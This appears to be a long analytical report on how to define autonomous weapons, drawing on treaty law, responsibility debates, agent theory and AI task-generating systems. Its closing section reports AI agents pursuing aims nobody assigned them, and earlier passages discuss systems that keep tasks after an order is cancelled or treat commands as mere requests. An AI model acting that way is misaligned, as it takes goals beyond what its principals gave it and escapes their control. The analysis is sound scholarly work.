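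It is harder to show that either government chose its wording to produce an empty category. Lundgren and Wood think that the British definition "appears to be designed to satisfy a political aim". The MoD knew in 2017 that the category was empty, and wrote that its terms were "tied to UK policy on the use of autonomous weapons". But the core of the definition dates from 2011, before the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons and before states began discussing them in Geneva. The MoD probably did not invent the definition to escape a treaty, and it is more fairly criticised for keeping it after the debate had made it convenient.

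For China, the evidence of motive is stronger but still circumstantial. China narrowed its description of these weapons, limited its proposed ban to their use and promoted swarm research in the same month. Wyatt sees this as an example of how a state can use a definition to gain influence over the development of autonomous weapons. China could answer that it had stated its limits openly and that other major powers were offering no ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recorded that the United States, Russia and Britain were among five states that explicitly rejected negotiating new law at that meeting.

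### The case for a high threshold

A type of weapon can be worth banning even if no examples exist yet. A ban is easiest to agree at that stage, because no armed force has to give up equipment it relies on and no company loses sales. China's model for such a ban is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before such lasers were common on the battlefield.

The comparison only partly supports China's proposal. By 1995, developers in the United States and China had built lasers that could damage eyesight, so negotiators knew what they were banning. The protocol also depends mainly on one property, whether a laser was specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. China's proposal for autonomous weapons requires five properties at once, and in its 2022 paper China itself asks for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

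A high threshold for full autonomy also keeps useful defensive weapons out of a ban. China argues that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence, and a ban that covered Phalanx would do so.

But a ban could exempt Phalanx without requiring all five characteristics. It could cover only lethal weapons that people can't stop, or exempt supervised weapons that defend ships and bases, as the Pentagon does in its review process. China's own paper suggests distinguishing offensive from defensive weapons, and weapons against equipment from weapons against people. Either distinction would exempt naval guns more directly than a rule about machines that evolve.

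The empty-category objection is also weaker when a state has real rules for weapons below the threshold. According to the 2017 doctrine, British unmanned aircraft go through legal reviews before entering service and operate under the same rules of engagement as crewed aircraft. For weapons it considers acceptable, China would require training, human-machine interaction and the ability to suspend the weapon, but it would let each country choose its own measures. A narrow ban does little harm if those measures are strict, but if they are weak, it may give the false impression that states have dealt with the problem.

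Over time, the British threshold might have become the more demanding of the two, because armies want the kind of machine it describes, a drone that understands a commander's purpose and works out the rest. CSIS's "end-to-end" autonomy, in which a person supplies a goal and the drone does everything else, comes close to it. If the MoD had kept its 2017 wording and its pledge, Britain might eventually have had to give up something valuable. China's ban would probably continue to require little sacrifice, since few commanders want a weapon that kills indiscriminately and can't be stopped. A ban on the proposed top tier would require even less, because it would cover only aircraft that leave the hangar without anyone having put them there for use.

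## Two scholarly definitions of autonomous weapons

Some scholars have looked for wording less tied to governments' interests. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared twelve official definitions and proposed a detailed new one, based largely on how the machine works. In November 2026, Lundgren and Wood replied that their definition was too demanding. Lundgren and Wood would rather assemble definitions from parts chosen to suit each purpose.

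### Taddeo and Blanchard's definition

Under Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, an autonomous weapon system is an artificial agent with the following features:

- At a minimum, it can "change its own internal states to achieve a given goal" in changing surroundings, without another agent directly intervening.
- It "may also" be able to change its own transition rules.
- Someone deploys it to use kinetic force against an object or a person.
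- It can identify, select or attack the target without another agent intervening.

An agent's internal state is its configuration at one moment, and a transition rule determines when it moves from one state to another. A simple state machine, which is a list of states and rules for moving between them, shows the difference. Imagine a drone with orders to destroy the radars in a valley:

| Present state | Event | Next state |
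|---|---|---|
| Searching | A signal matches the radar data on board | Attacking |
| Attacking | The signal disappears for 10 seconds | Searching |
| Searching | The drone's timer reaches 20 minutes | Flying to the next part of the valley |
| Flying to the next part of the valley | The drone arrives | Searching |

The drone changes its internal state when it goes from searching to attacking. Sometimes it changes state without any new signal from outside, as when its timer runs out. The rows of the table are its transition rules, and this drone can't alter them. A more capable drone might change a rule itself. For example, it might notice that crews often switch off their radar for half a minute to escape an attack, and lengthen the wait in the second row from 10 seconds to 40.

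Both drones still have the goal of destroying the radars in the valley. "A given goal" could mean "a particular goal", but the definition also requires someone to deploy the weapon for a purpose, so people supply at least its general aim. The definition doesn't mention a drone that gives up on radars and begins attacking power stations for reasons of its own.

Landmines fall outside the definition because they pursue no goal and only react to a trigger. Both systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn can qualify. The definition would probably cover some existing weapons, such as Harpy and Phalanx.

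Taddeo and Blanchard also separate autonomy from control. They criticise a 2016 French definition under which an autonomous weapon has no link to the military chain of command. In their view, a machine can be fully autonomous while an officer supervises it, so they treat whether a human is in, on or out of the loop as a matter of how the weapon is used. This is a problem for the proposed definition, which requires negligible human influence for the top tier. The same machine could then leave the tier when a technician connected a radio and return when the radio failed.

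Some of the official statements they collected are closer to the proposed definition than their own definition is. In 2020, Germany described lethal autonomous weapons as ones that "completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their employment", which resembles the building condition. Israel said in 2018 that machines that "develop, create or activate themselves" belong in science fiction films. In 2019, the experts at the Geneva talks listed the ability to modify goals and to "self-initiate" among the potential characteristics of these technologies. Diplomats had considered machines that set their own goals or start themselves, but they disagreed on whether to take them seriously.

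### Lundgren and Wood's modules

Lundgren and Wood criticize both broad and demanding definitions. Read literally, the American definition could cover a combat dog, or a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition leaves out weapons that jam signals or attack computer networks, because these don't use kinetic force. It also depends on why someone deploys the weapon, so a drone armed with missiles would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its crew sent it out only to take photographs.

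They propose a short base definition instead. An autonomous weapon system is a machine-based weapon that, once activated and if it is working properly, can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". "Machine-based" excludes the dog, and "if it is working properly" prevents a weapon from escaping regulation just because it is broken. Anyone who needs a narrower definition can add modules to this base.

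The four main modules can describe the proposed top tier as follows:

| Module | What it specifies | Entry for the proposed top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Level of autonomy | How independent the system is, and whether it can change its states, programming or goals | The highest level: it creates its own tasks |
| Function | Which steps the system carries out by itself | Creating tasks; other functions not stated |
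| Lethality | Whether its designers meant it to kill | Open |
| Target type | People or objects | Open |

Six narrower modules, covering features such as mobility, swarming and cyberattack, also remain open. The full definition of the top tier would be a machine-based weapon that, once activated, creates its own tasks and then finds and engages targets for them with no human input at the time.

This version is clearer than the original but leaves out part of it. "No human input at the time" covers only run-time influence. The building condition is also missing, since "once activated" implies that something switches the weapon on and doesn't rule out a person. The usual list of functions is too short as well. Lundgren and Wood suggest a military sequence called F2T2EA (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which starts when somebody already wants a target. A system that decides whether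 there should be a mission at all would need a step before "find".

The open entries would matter a great deal to a regulator, because a machine that invents its own missions to jam radios would be in the same tier as one that invents missions to bomb cities. Someone drafting a ban might want to specify lethality and target type in order to treat the two differently.

Original tasks conflict more deeply with the scheme's starting point, its general definition of autonomous systems. Lundgren and Wood define these as machines that pursue processes furthering a broader goal "set by a human deployer", and they treat autonomous weapons as a subcategory. Derived tasks fit this definition well, because a drone that inspects a bridge to protect a convoy is furthering its commander's goal. But a weapon that served only its own purposes would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon without meeting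 that of an autonomous system, which is contradictory if one is a type of the other. Lundgren and Wood could drop the reference to a human deployer, but its inclusion shows how natural it is to assume that goals come from people, even when building a flexible scheme.

### Whether a demanding definition prejudges the law

Lundgren and Wood's most serious charge against Taddeo and Blanchard is one that also applies to China's 2018 list: the definition makes autonomous weapons illegal before anyone has debated them. Their argument relies on Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and has five steps:

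1. The definition makes it essential that a weapon can change its internal states, and potentially its programming, by itself.
2. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".
3. Reviewers can't determine this for a weapon that may behave differently after they have tested it.
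4. Article 51 prohibits weapons that can't be aimed at a specific military objective, or whose effects can't be limited as the Protocol requires. An unpredictable weapon could fail either test.
5. Every weapon that meets the definition is therefore unlawful, and the only reasonable policy is to ban them all.

Taddeo and Blanchard's best answer is to deny the first step. Under their definition, a weapon "may also" change its transition rules, so this ability is optional, and they state that a rule-based system can qualify. The ability to change internal states is harmless by itself. The drone in the table changes its internal state every time it starts an attack, and reviewers can test all four of its rules. The definition treats control separately, so it also allows for an officer who supervises the weapon and can stop it.

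The answer works for simple machines but less well for neural networks. Taddeo and Blanchard count a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, as part of its internal state. Changing the weights during use changes how the network responds to every later input, which makes it hard to distinguish a change of state from a change of rule. Lundgren and Wood add that Taddeo and Blanchard's later criticisms of autonomous weapons assume that the weapons keep learning. Taddeo and Blanchard also raise the Article 36 problem, but as a reason for definitions to mention learning, so that lawyers don't overlook it.

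The third step is also too strong. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that reviewers can do more than pass or ban a weapon. If it would be unlawful only in some circumstances, they can restrict it to defence, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under direct human control. They may have to reject it if such measures are impossible or inadequate. The law article *Machine Learning Weapons* (2020) similarly argues that safeguards can keep weapons that learn within the law.

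One safeguard for the radar-hunting drone might be a limit on what it can rewrite. If engineers let it vary its waiting time only between 5 and 60 seconds, reviewers could test the whole range before anyone used it. A drone that could rewrite its list of what counts as a radar would be far harder to approve, because it might learn to attack hospital equipment. In Buchan's view, a material change makes an existing weapon "new" and requires another review, but a lesser change does not. That rule is easy to apply when engineers install an update but difficult when the weapon changes itself during a battle.

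Even a sound argument from Article 36 would not keep such weapons out of service everywhere. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, although both review their weapons. More than 170 states have joined, but fewer than 20 states are known to carry out reviews.

The charge is also much weaker against a definition that covers only the top tier, as it is against China's 2022 list of unacceptable weapons. Lundgren and Wood themselves see a use for a narrow category of weapons that learn during use, because these would probably be illegal and worth banning in advance. The proposed definition could provide a similar category for weapons that create their own tasks, without implying anything about Phalanx.

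### Creating tasks without rewriting the program

A system can create tasks without changing its own program. A chess program with fixed code plays games that nobody has seen before. Similarly, a military planning program with fixed code and weights could use each day's intelligence to produce missions that its makers never imagined. Lundgren and Wood's argument about self-modification doesn't apply to such a system, because reviewers could test exactly the program that the military would use in war.

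Reviewers would still have trouble because, as in the Pentagon's review, they would have no list of missions to assess if the system creates its own. Article 36 also covers new *methods* of warfare, which Buchan explains as general ways of using a weapon, such as attacking with swarms of drones. A planning program might invent a new method using only drones that had already passed review, and nobody would have examined that method unless the program paused for human review.

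A program that fires no weapons itself would also be subject to review. Buchan considers Israel's targeting program Lavender a *means* of warfare because it contributes directly to attacks, even though people make the final decisions. The same reasoning would cover a program that creates missions for other machines. But any requirements that reviewers might impose would be of little use if they depended on a commander to follow them. In a system that met the building condition, engineers would have to build every requirement into the machine.

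Article 51 raises the more basic question of whether a person must aim the weapon. A commander directs a weapon by giving it a goal from which it derives tasks, but no person directs a weapon at anything when it creates original tasks. A defender could reply that the machine aims itself, perhaps very accurately, and that the article exists to protect civilians from indiscriminate attacks. That reading is reasonable, but it would be a strange defence from a state whose weapon had started an unauthorised campaign.

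Whether a weapon meets the requirement to limit its effects depends on what "negligible human influence" means. If the phrase refers only to run time, engineers could have limited the machine's fuel, range and ammunition beforehand, and the weapon might be lawful. If it also includes design time, nobody has set any limits, and the weapon breaches Article 51 almost by definition. Only this wider reading of the proposed definition therefore prejudges the law in the way Lundgren and Wood object to.

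### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A weapon could pass a legal review and still leave nobody to blame for an atrocity. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

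Blame for an attack on the wrong targets could fall on the programmers, unless they warned the buyers, who then accepted the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Commanding officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts that they can answer for existing weapons in the same way, but thinks it would be unfair to punish them for the decisions of a machine that really chooses its own targets. Their orders would influence those decisions without determining them.

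The machine is the remaining candidate for responsibility. Sparrow argues that holding it responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, and that punishing it requires that it can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy or remorse. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. Its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put a person at risk.

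Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, because the least we owe our enemies is that somebody takes responsibility for killing them. If nobody can fairly answer for the deaths a weapon causes, he considers using it wrong. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too immature to bear the blame.

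The argument is strongest for machines in the proposed top tier. Sparrow says a fully autonomous agent acts for ends that it has "in some sense, chosen", which is close to the idea of an original task. The commander's orders explain very little if the aircraft killed the prisoners for a purpose of its own, but they explain a good deal if it killed them because the commander had told it to clear the valley by nightfall no matter what. Sparrow sometimes writes as if a machine's choosing targets were enough to remove the commander's responsibility, but Harpy chooses targets, and its crew can fairly be held responsible for sending it to hunt radars near a town.

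Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted weapons, also fail to express respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply, calls that distinction illusory. The reply is somewhat persuasive, since a landmine or a shell fired from miles away hardly expresses respect for the person it kills. But it doesn't address Sparrow's 2007 argument, which is about who can take the blame.

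### "A loop of its own"

*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons by the legal scholar Nathan Reitinger, puts machines like Sparrow's in a separate category. It adds a fourth kind of system, with "a loop of its own", to the usual ones in, on and out of the loop. Such a machine would have something like moral agency, and might debate the merits of an action or seem to express free will. Reitinger asks why anyone except the machine should be responsible if it did wrong "on its own accord", and sees this as a true accountability gap.

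Reitinger thinks no such system exists and that even artificial general intelligence might not qualify. Today's weapons are tools that people operate, even if the operator only switches them on. The subtitle of Reitinger's earlier article, *Algorithmic Choice and Superior Responsibility* (2016), describes the same boundary as "the line between actors and tools".

The fourth category resembles the proposed top tier, but it depends on moral agency rather than on whether the machine creates its own tasks. A human soldier has moral agency and can refuse an unlawful order, yet still receives missions from a commander. A machine like that would have a loop of its own without creating its own tasks. A crude program that chose missions at random would create its own tasks without having moral agency. Reitinger's test is more useful for deciding whether to blame the machine. The proposed test is easier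 to apply, since investigators can search a system's orders and records for the source of a mission but can't easily establish whether the system has free will.

### Whether the people behind the weapon remain answerable

Many writers reply that Sparrow excuses people too easily. *Warfare* calls the person who activates an out-of-the-loop weapon a better candidate for blame than the weapon, though it concedes that this may seem unfair when the machine acts unpredictably. Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, argues that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and attributes any gap in responsibility to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. It warns that leaders may use a machine's output as "moral insulation", so that killing feels technically authorised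 and nobody feels personally responsible.

Armies already let officers work out how to fulfil a commander's purpose while keeping the commander answerable. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice, called mission command, in which the commander also sets the acceptable risk. Under Australian doctrine, a commander's attributes include responsibility and accountability. This suits derived tasks well, because the commander chose the goal they serve and how much freedom to allow. However, it doesn't fully carry over to machines. A court can try a captain who commits a war crime under mission command, as well as examine the commander's orders, but it could hold only the commander to account for the same act by a machine.

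Champagne and Tonkens offer another solution in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". For instance, a defence minister might accept responsibility for everything a group of drones did. This weakens Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, since the minister would have agreed to the terms. It might also make the minister more careful about approving the drones, provided the penalty was real.

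Criminal responsibility is harder to establish than moral responsibility. A commander or programmer who helped cause an unlawful attack can be convicted only if they acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains. These are difficult to prove when the weapon behaves unpredictably. Bo's *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) discusses the same problem in a reply to the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who compares mistakes made with autonomous weapons to mistakes that humans make. The comparison is relevant because a soldier who kills civilians through an honest error may not be guilty of a war crime either. But it doesn't apply to Sparrow's case, because the attack on the prisoners was not a mistake.

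Most of these replies would not apply to a system that met the proposed definition, because no officer would have fielded it, switched it on or given it a goal. Only the people who decided to build it would be left to hold responsible. Sparrow's comparison with parents is weak here, since parents don't arm their children, and the builders would have chosen the machine's weapons, as Kahn's engineers would have chosen the trigger for his doomsday machine.

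A closer comparison is with someone who releases a tiger in a crowded market. That person can't predict whom the tiger will attack, but has clearly done wrong by releasing it. The builders could be reckless in the same way, and their lack of influence afterwards would count against them. A court might still struggle to convict them of killing particular prisoners in a war that began ten years later. States could avoid that difficulty by making it a crime to build the machine, so that a prosecutor would not have to connect its builders with any particular attack.

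## AI agents that generate tasks

Task creation is easier to examine in software than in weapons because programs already write their own tasks, and their developers have often published how they do it. The theory predates these programs and began by distinguishing the choice of a goal from the choice of how to reach it.

### Choosing means and choosing goals

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished *executive* autonomy from *motivational* autonomy in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). An agent with executive autonomy decides how to carry out a goal, as a taxi driver chooses the route. An agent with motivational autonomy has its own goals, like the passenger who decided to go to the airport. Castelfranchi called motivational autonomy the complete form of autonomy in his slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011).

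The slides also describe autonomy as a relation, in which an agent is autonomous *from* somebody, in a certain context and for a certain goal. A factory robot might be independent of the shift supervisor but completely dependent on the engineer who wrote its goals. This distinction is close to the one between run-time and design-time influence. Treating autonomy as a relation explains why people can disagree about whether the same machine is autonomous without either side being wrong.

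Castelfranchi lists several places a goal can come from. Applied to a drone, they look like this:

| Source of the goal | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Designers build it in (in animals, evolution does) | Keep enough fuel to get home |
| Adopted | The agent takes it over from an order, a rule or a request | Watch this strait |
| Discovered by reasoning | The agent finds it while planning, as a means to another goal | Fly lower to get under the cloud |
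| Learned | Among other ways, something that was a means becomes an end | Seek out busy harbours, after training that rewarded finding ships |

A goal the drone discovers by reasoning is a derived task. The learned goal of visiting harbours is the best candidate for an original task, because nobody ordered or wanted the drone to visit them.

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines autonomy by the ability to generate goals. In this framework, an object becomes an agent when it serves a goal, so even a coffee cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Some agents must therefore generate their own goals, and only these are autonomous. They generate them from *motivations*, which are desires or preferences that don't describe any particular state of the world. For example,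 greed is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal it might produce.

Their example is a robot in a car plant with three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot normally fits tyres, but when its battery runs low, it may drop that goal and create the goal of recharging. If it is about to overheat, it can create the goal of pausing.

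A later chapter by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, *Autonomy*, explains how such a robot could choose. Each motivation has a kind, a strength, and a marker for whether the strength is fixed or can change. In one version, the strongest motivation determines what the robot does. If achievement is fixed at 0.6 and hunger climbs from 0.2 to 0.7 as the battery drains, the robot stops fitting tyres and searches a stored collection of known goals for one that will reduce its hunger.

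So the robot "generates" a goal roughly by choosing from a list that engineers wrote, based on motivations they gave it. Luck and d'Inverno still count the robot as autonomous because nobody imposes the goal at the time, and they regard autonomy as all or nothing. Under the proposed definition, recharging is a derived task because people gave the robot the aim of maintaining its power.

The theory also gives armies a reason to avoid motivational autonomy. Such an agent adopts someone else's goal only if that serves its own motivations, so it would treat a commander's order as a request. In a short paper also called *Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno warn that the strong form could be "very dangerous" in controlling tanks or missiles. They add that, by definition, nobody can control it from outside, although designers can choose motivations that guide the agent from within.

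### A program that writes its own task list

Software that creates tasks became widely known in 2023 with BabyAGI, a small Python program by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima. It used a language model to plan and carry out work. According to its documentation, *babyagi*, the program had only 105 lines of code and repeated four steps:

1. It takes the first task from a list.
2. It sends the task and the overall objective to a language model, which attempts the task.
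3. It stores the result in a database, so that later steps can use it.
4. It asks the language model for new tasks, based on the objective, the latest result and the tasks still waiting, and then puts the list in a new order.

For example, a program given the objective "organise a conference on river pollution" might start by listing possible speakers. Based on the result, it could add tasks such as checking the speakers' recent work, comparing venues and drafting invitations. The user need not have thought of any of these. The loop has no built-in end, so the program can keep adding tasks as long as someone pays for the language model.

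However, the user supplies the objective, as IBM's Belcic and Stryker note in *What is BabyAGI?*, and can also set the first task. Every new task is supposed to serve that objective. BabyAGI is therefore a clear case of executive autonomy, even though one of its functions is named "task_creation_agent". It is now a historical example, since the project's directory entry on Ecosyste.ms, *BabyAGI*, lists the 2023 version as archived.

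Companies that sell much more capable agents define them in similar terms. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, which refers to systems that accomplish tasks "on your behalf", and Anthropic's, under which language models keep control over "how they accomplish tasks". Under both definitions, the user chooses the goal.

### Models that set their own training problems

Some newer systems aren't even given an objective in words. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on problems it invented itself. Developers usually train reasoning models on large collections of questions and answers prepared by experts. The researchers wanted to do without these, partly because experts can't keep producing enough of them for training.

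The problems concern short computer programs. Each has three parts: a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. If the program doubles a number and adds 1, an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The model practises working out one part from the others:

- in *deduction*, it predicts the output from the program and the input;
- in *abduction*, it finds an input that would produce the output;
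- in *induction*, it works out the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

The same model writes problems and solves them. It looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one. Ordinary Python software runs the program in the new problem, rejects it if it fails, and calculates the right answer. The model then tries to solve the problem, and Python checks the result. Training rewards the model for its performance at both writing and solving problems.

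The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If *r* is the share of attempts that succeed, then:

**reward = 1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1**

The proposer earns nothing for a problem that the solver always or never gets right, since the model can learn little from such problems. It earns 0.25 if the solver succeeds in six attempts out of eight, and 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two. The model is therefore rewarded for proposing problems at the edge of its ability, and it has to make them harder as it improves.

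Zhao and colleagues report that their model beat earlier ones trained in a comparable way on human-made problems by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Training on coding problems the models made themselves also raised the average mathematics scores of two of their models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. But a version built on Meta's Llama model occasionally wrote out worrying trains of thought, which the researchers took as a sign that such training needs more work on safety.

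Researchers have since applied the idea to longer tasks. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer and solver are separate models that start out identical. The proposer explores a simulated environment and builds tasks out of several subtasks, and the solver attempts each task eight times so that the program can estimate its difficulty. As the solver improves, the proposer has to explore further and combine subtasks into longer sequences.

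These systems come closer to creating their own tasks than BabyAGI does, because no person writes an objective for each run of problems. The reward works much like one of Luck and d'Inverno's motivations. Like curiosity, it favors a certain kind of problem without specifying any particular one. But the researchers chose the reward, the three types of problem and the software that checks the answers, so the model can't decide to study chemistry or to stop studying. Its problems are derived tasks that serve the researchers' goal of building a model that reasons better.

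A weapon could also learn from practice problems it set for itself and still perform only the tasks people assign it in use, just as a pilot can design their own training exercises without gaining the right to choose their own missions. An inspector who found a task generator in a weapon's software would therefore need to check whether it ran only in training.

### "Keep this strait open"

Consider a commander who gives a planning system one order: keep this strait open to merchant ships. The system controls drones, patrol boats and missiles. It works out what would keep the strait open, then what each of those results requires, and so on. Part of its plan might look like this, with a number for how many steps each task is from the order:

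- **0. Keep the strait open** (the commander's order)
  - **1. Know what is in the strait**
    - 2. Fly a drone along the northern shore every six hours
    - 2. Track small boats that leave the three nearest harbours
  - **1. Protect merchant ships**
    - 2. Escort a group of tankers at dawn
  - **1. Prevent attacks on shipping**
    - 2. Stop the enemy from laying mines
      - 3. Sink boats that are carrying mines
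      - 3. Destroy the depot where the enemy stores the mines
        - 4. Disable the air defences around the depot
          - 5. Cut their power by striking an electricity substation

The commander did not ask for any of the tasks below the top line. Most officers would expect the patrols and the escort, but the strike on the depot takes the fighting from the sea to the land and might start a war the commander was trying to prevent. The substation may also supply a town.

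A fixed depth, such as three steps from the order, is a poor cutoff for deciding which tasks are the system's own, because depth depends on how finely the planner divides its work. If an engineer removed "stop the enemy from laying mines" as a separate step, the strike on the depot would move from depth 3 to depth 2 without any change in what the system does. Depth also doesn't match importance. If the drone on the northern shore needs fuel, and a fuel truck needs a new tyre, then fitting the tyre is at least four steps from the order, even though it is an unimportant task.

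A commander's surprise at a task is poor evidence of where the task came from, though it is more useful for deciding what to check. Good human staff officers often surprise a commander with a plan that serves the order very well, and a task the system created itself might be predictable if the system had done the same thing before.

A change in the kind of action is even more useful. The commander could approve target types and an attack area in advance, and require the system to ask before going beyond them. The system could then plan escorts by itself but would have to ask before striking the depot. This would be a sensible limit on derived tasks, but it wouldn't show that the strike was the system's own task in any deeper sense, since destroying the mines would help keep the strait open.

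### Cancelling the order

Castelfranchi's account of adopted goals suggests a more exact test. An agent adopts another's goal when it takes on the goal because it believes the other has it, and keeps it only as long as it believes this. A derived task should depend on the order in the same way, so if the commander cancels the order, the agent no longer has a reason to do any task in the tree.

Engineers could try this in a simulator by letting the planner build its tree, cancelling the order, confirming that the system had registered the cancellation, and seeing which tasks remained. A few should remain, such as bringing the drones home, because they serve standing instructions. But if the system kept tracking boats from the three harbours for weeks, though no instruction called for it, tracking boats would have become an end in itself.

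The test must confirm that the system registered the message. Kahn's doomsday machine would also carry on after its owners changed their minds, but only because it could not receive the message, and a drone with a broken radio would do the same. The test could also miss a system that behaved well in the simulator but differently at sea. Its practical advantage is that nobody has to settle what the machine "really" wants.

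Three readings of the task condition are now possible, and they give very different results.

| Reading: a task is the system's own if... | What qualifies | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ...no person specified it | Every task below the top of the tree; BabyAGI; a car's navigation system that decides to leave the motorway at the next exit | Almost any planner qualifies |
| ...nothing that people did explains it | Probably nothing | Designers and training lie behind everything a machine does |
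| ...it serves no goal that a person gave the system | The harbour-seeking drone; boat tracking that outlives its purpose | The examples look like malfunctions |

Under the loose reading, a program of about a hundred lines can reach the top level of autonomy. The strict reading requires a goal that originates entirely within the machine. Even people may not have such goals, since Castelfranchi's list of sources includes evolution. A general who invaded a neighbouring country out of ambition would fail the strict test if his ambition came from his upbringing, and a definition that excludes him as well as the machine leaves the top level empty.

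The remaining reading matches the definition of an original task. It works because a cause is different from a purpose. The engineers caused the drone's tendency to visit harbours by rewarding it for finding ships, but they never gave it the goal of visiting harbours, and none of their orders or the commander's would justify the trip. Under this reading, human influence at the design stage doesn't by itself determine whether a task is original.

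The definition also has the uncomfortable result that the only systems that meet it are those deliberately built to choose their own purposes and those that have gone wrong in some way.

### Who sets the goal in military systems

Military developers are working on systems that would plan at least part of the strait operation by themselves. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) uses the term *full mission autonomy* for a weapon that receives a broad goal, then develops and executes its own plan of attack. This would be a large step beyond Harpy, but it is an extreme form of executive autonomy rather than the proposed top tier, because somebody still gives the weapon its goal.

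Much of the work on full mission autonomy concerns air combat. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Turkish Bayraktar Kızılelma are uncrewed aircraft that their developers intend to be fully autonomous across a range of tasks. Wood and colleagues include them among what air forces call *collaborative combat aircraft*. Developers mostly intend these aircraft to fly as wingmen, in a group directed by a human in the air. The human would say what to attack or protect, and the aircraft would work out much of the rest, possibly including which targets to engage and when to release a weapon.

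The German company Helsing has put similar abilities into an existing fighter. It tested its Centaur software on a Saab Gripen E, giving the software full control of flying and air-to-air combat against another Gripen flown by a human pilot. A person on board the Gripen E supervised. Helsing trained the software by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and said that it could gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. Centaur chose its manoeuvres and tactics, but the people who arranged the test had decided before take-off that it would fight.

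Centaur's test was also narrower than a mission with a broad goal, because it was supervised and involved one known opponent. Centaur did not have to decide whether an unidentified aircraft was hostile, or whether to shoot at all with an airliner nearby. Its success is good evidence that software can fly and fight, but provides little evidence about whether it could plan a campaign.

Planning software is a better match for the strait example, since it could produce the tree without flying anything. In the United States, Palantir sells MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars and social media. Palantir says it can alert users when conditions they have defined occur. The company has also delivered two of its Titan vehicles, trucks with AI software that helps with targeting, to the US Army, though Wood and colleagues note that outsiders know little about exactly what the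 software does. In both cases the software supports people who are already planning an operation.

Annett and Giordano (2025), two scholars at the US National Defense University, propose in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that engineers write the system's basic logic, commanders set the limits of each mission, and supervisors in the field keep the power to override the system. They would give software more freedom to gather intelligence than to choose or attack targets. They also warn against calling a whole system autonomous just because some of its functions are, an argument similar to the Defense Science Board's objection to levels of autonomy.

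*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed design, not yet built, for the Brazilian armed forces. An officer makes a request, and a coordinating program splits it into subtasks for specialised agents, which might compare two forces' equipment, recommend a route or suggest how to respond to a new radar. A human must then approve any recommendation that could affect weapons or operations. In the strait, this system could suggest striking the depot and list the air defences to disable first, but it could not order either action.

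| System | Who sets the goal | What the system works out |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative combat aircraft | A human directing the group | How to fly its part of the mission, possibly including which targets to engage |
| Centaur on the Gripen E | The people who arranged the test | Manoeuvres and tactics |
| MetaConstellation | Its users, who also define the alerts | What the data show |
| The design by Braga and colleagues | The officer who makes the request | Subtasks and recommendations |

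People set the goal in every row of the table. The evidence here suggests that armed forces want machines that need less instruction, but it shows no sign that they want machines to choose their own goals. Pressure on the people in charge could still reduce their role. Wood and colleagues point out that pilots will have more to track as they direct increasingly sophisticated aircraft, and that commanders may come to see humans as slowing the fight down. A tired pilot might then give broader orders and check fewer of the resulting tasks. The system would create more layers of tasks under each order, although a human would still formally give it.

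### Tasks that nobody intended

AI agents may create original tasks that nobody wanted. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI's agents had pursued aims nobody had assigned them. A military planning system built on similar models might do the same, and the definition doesn't specify whether this would put it in the top tier.

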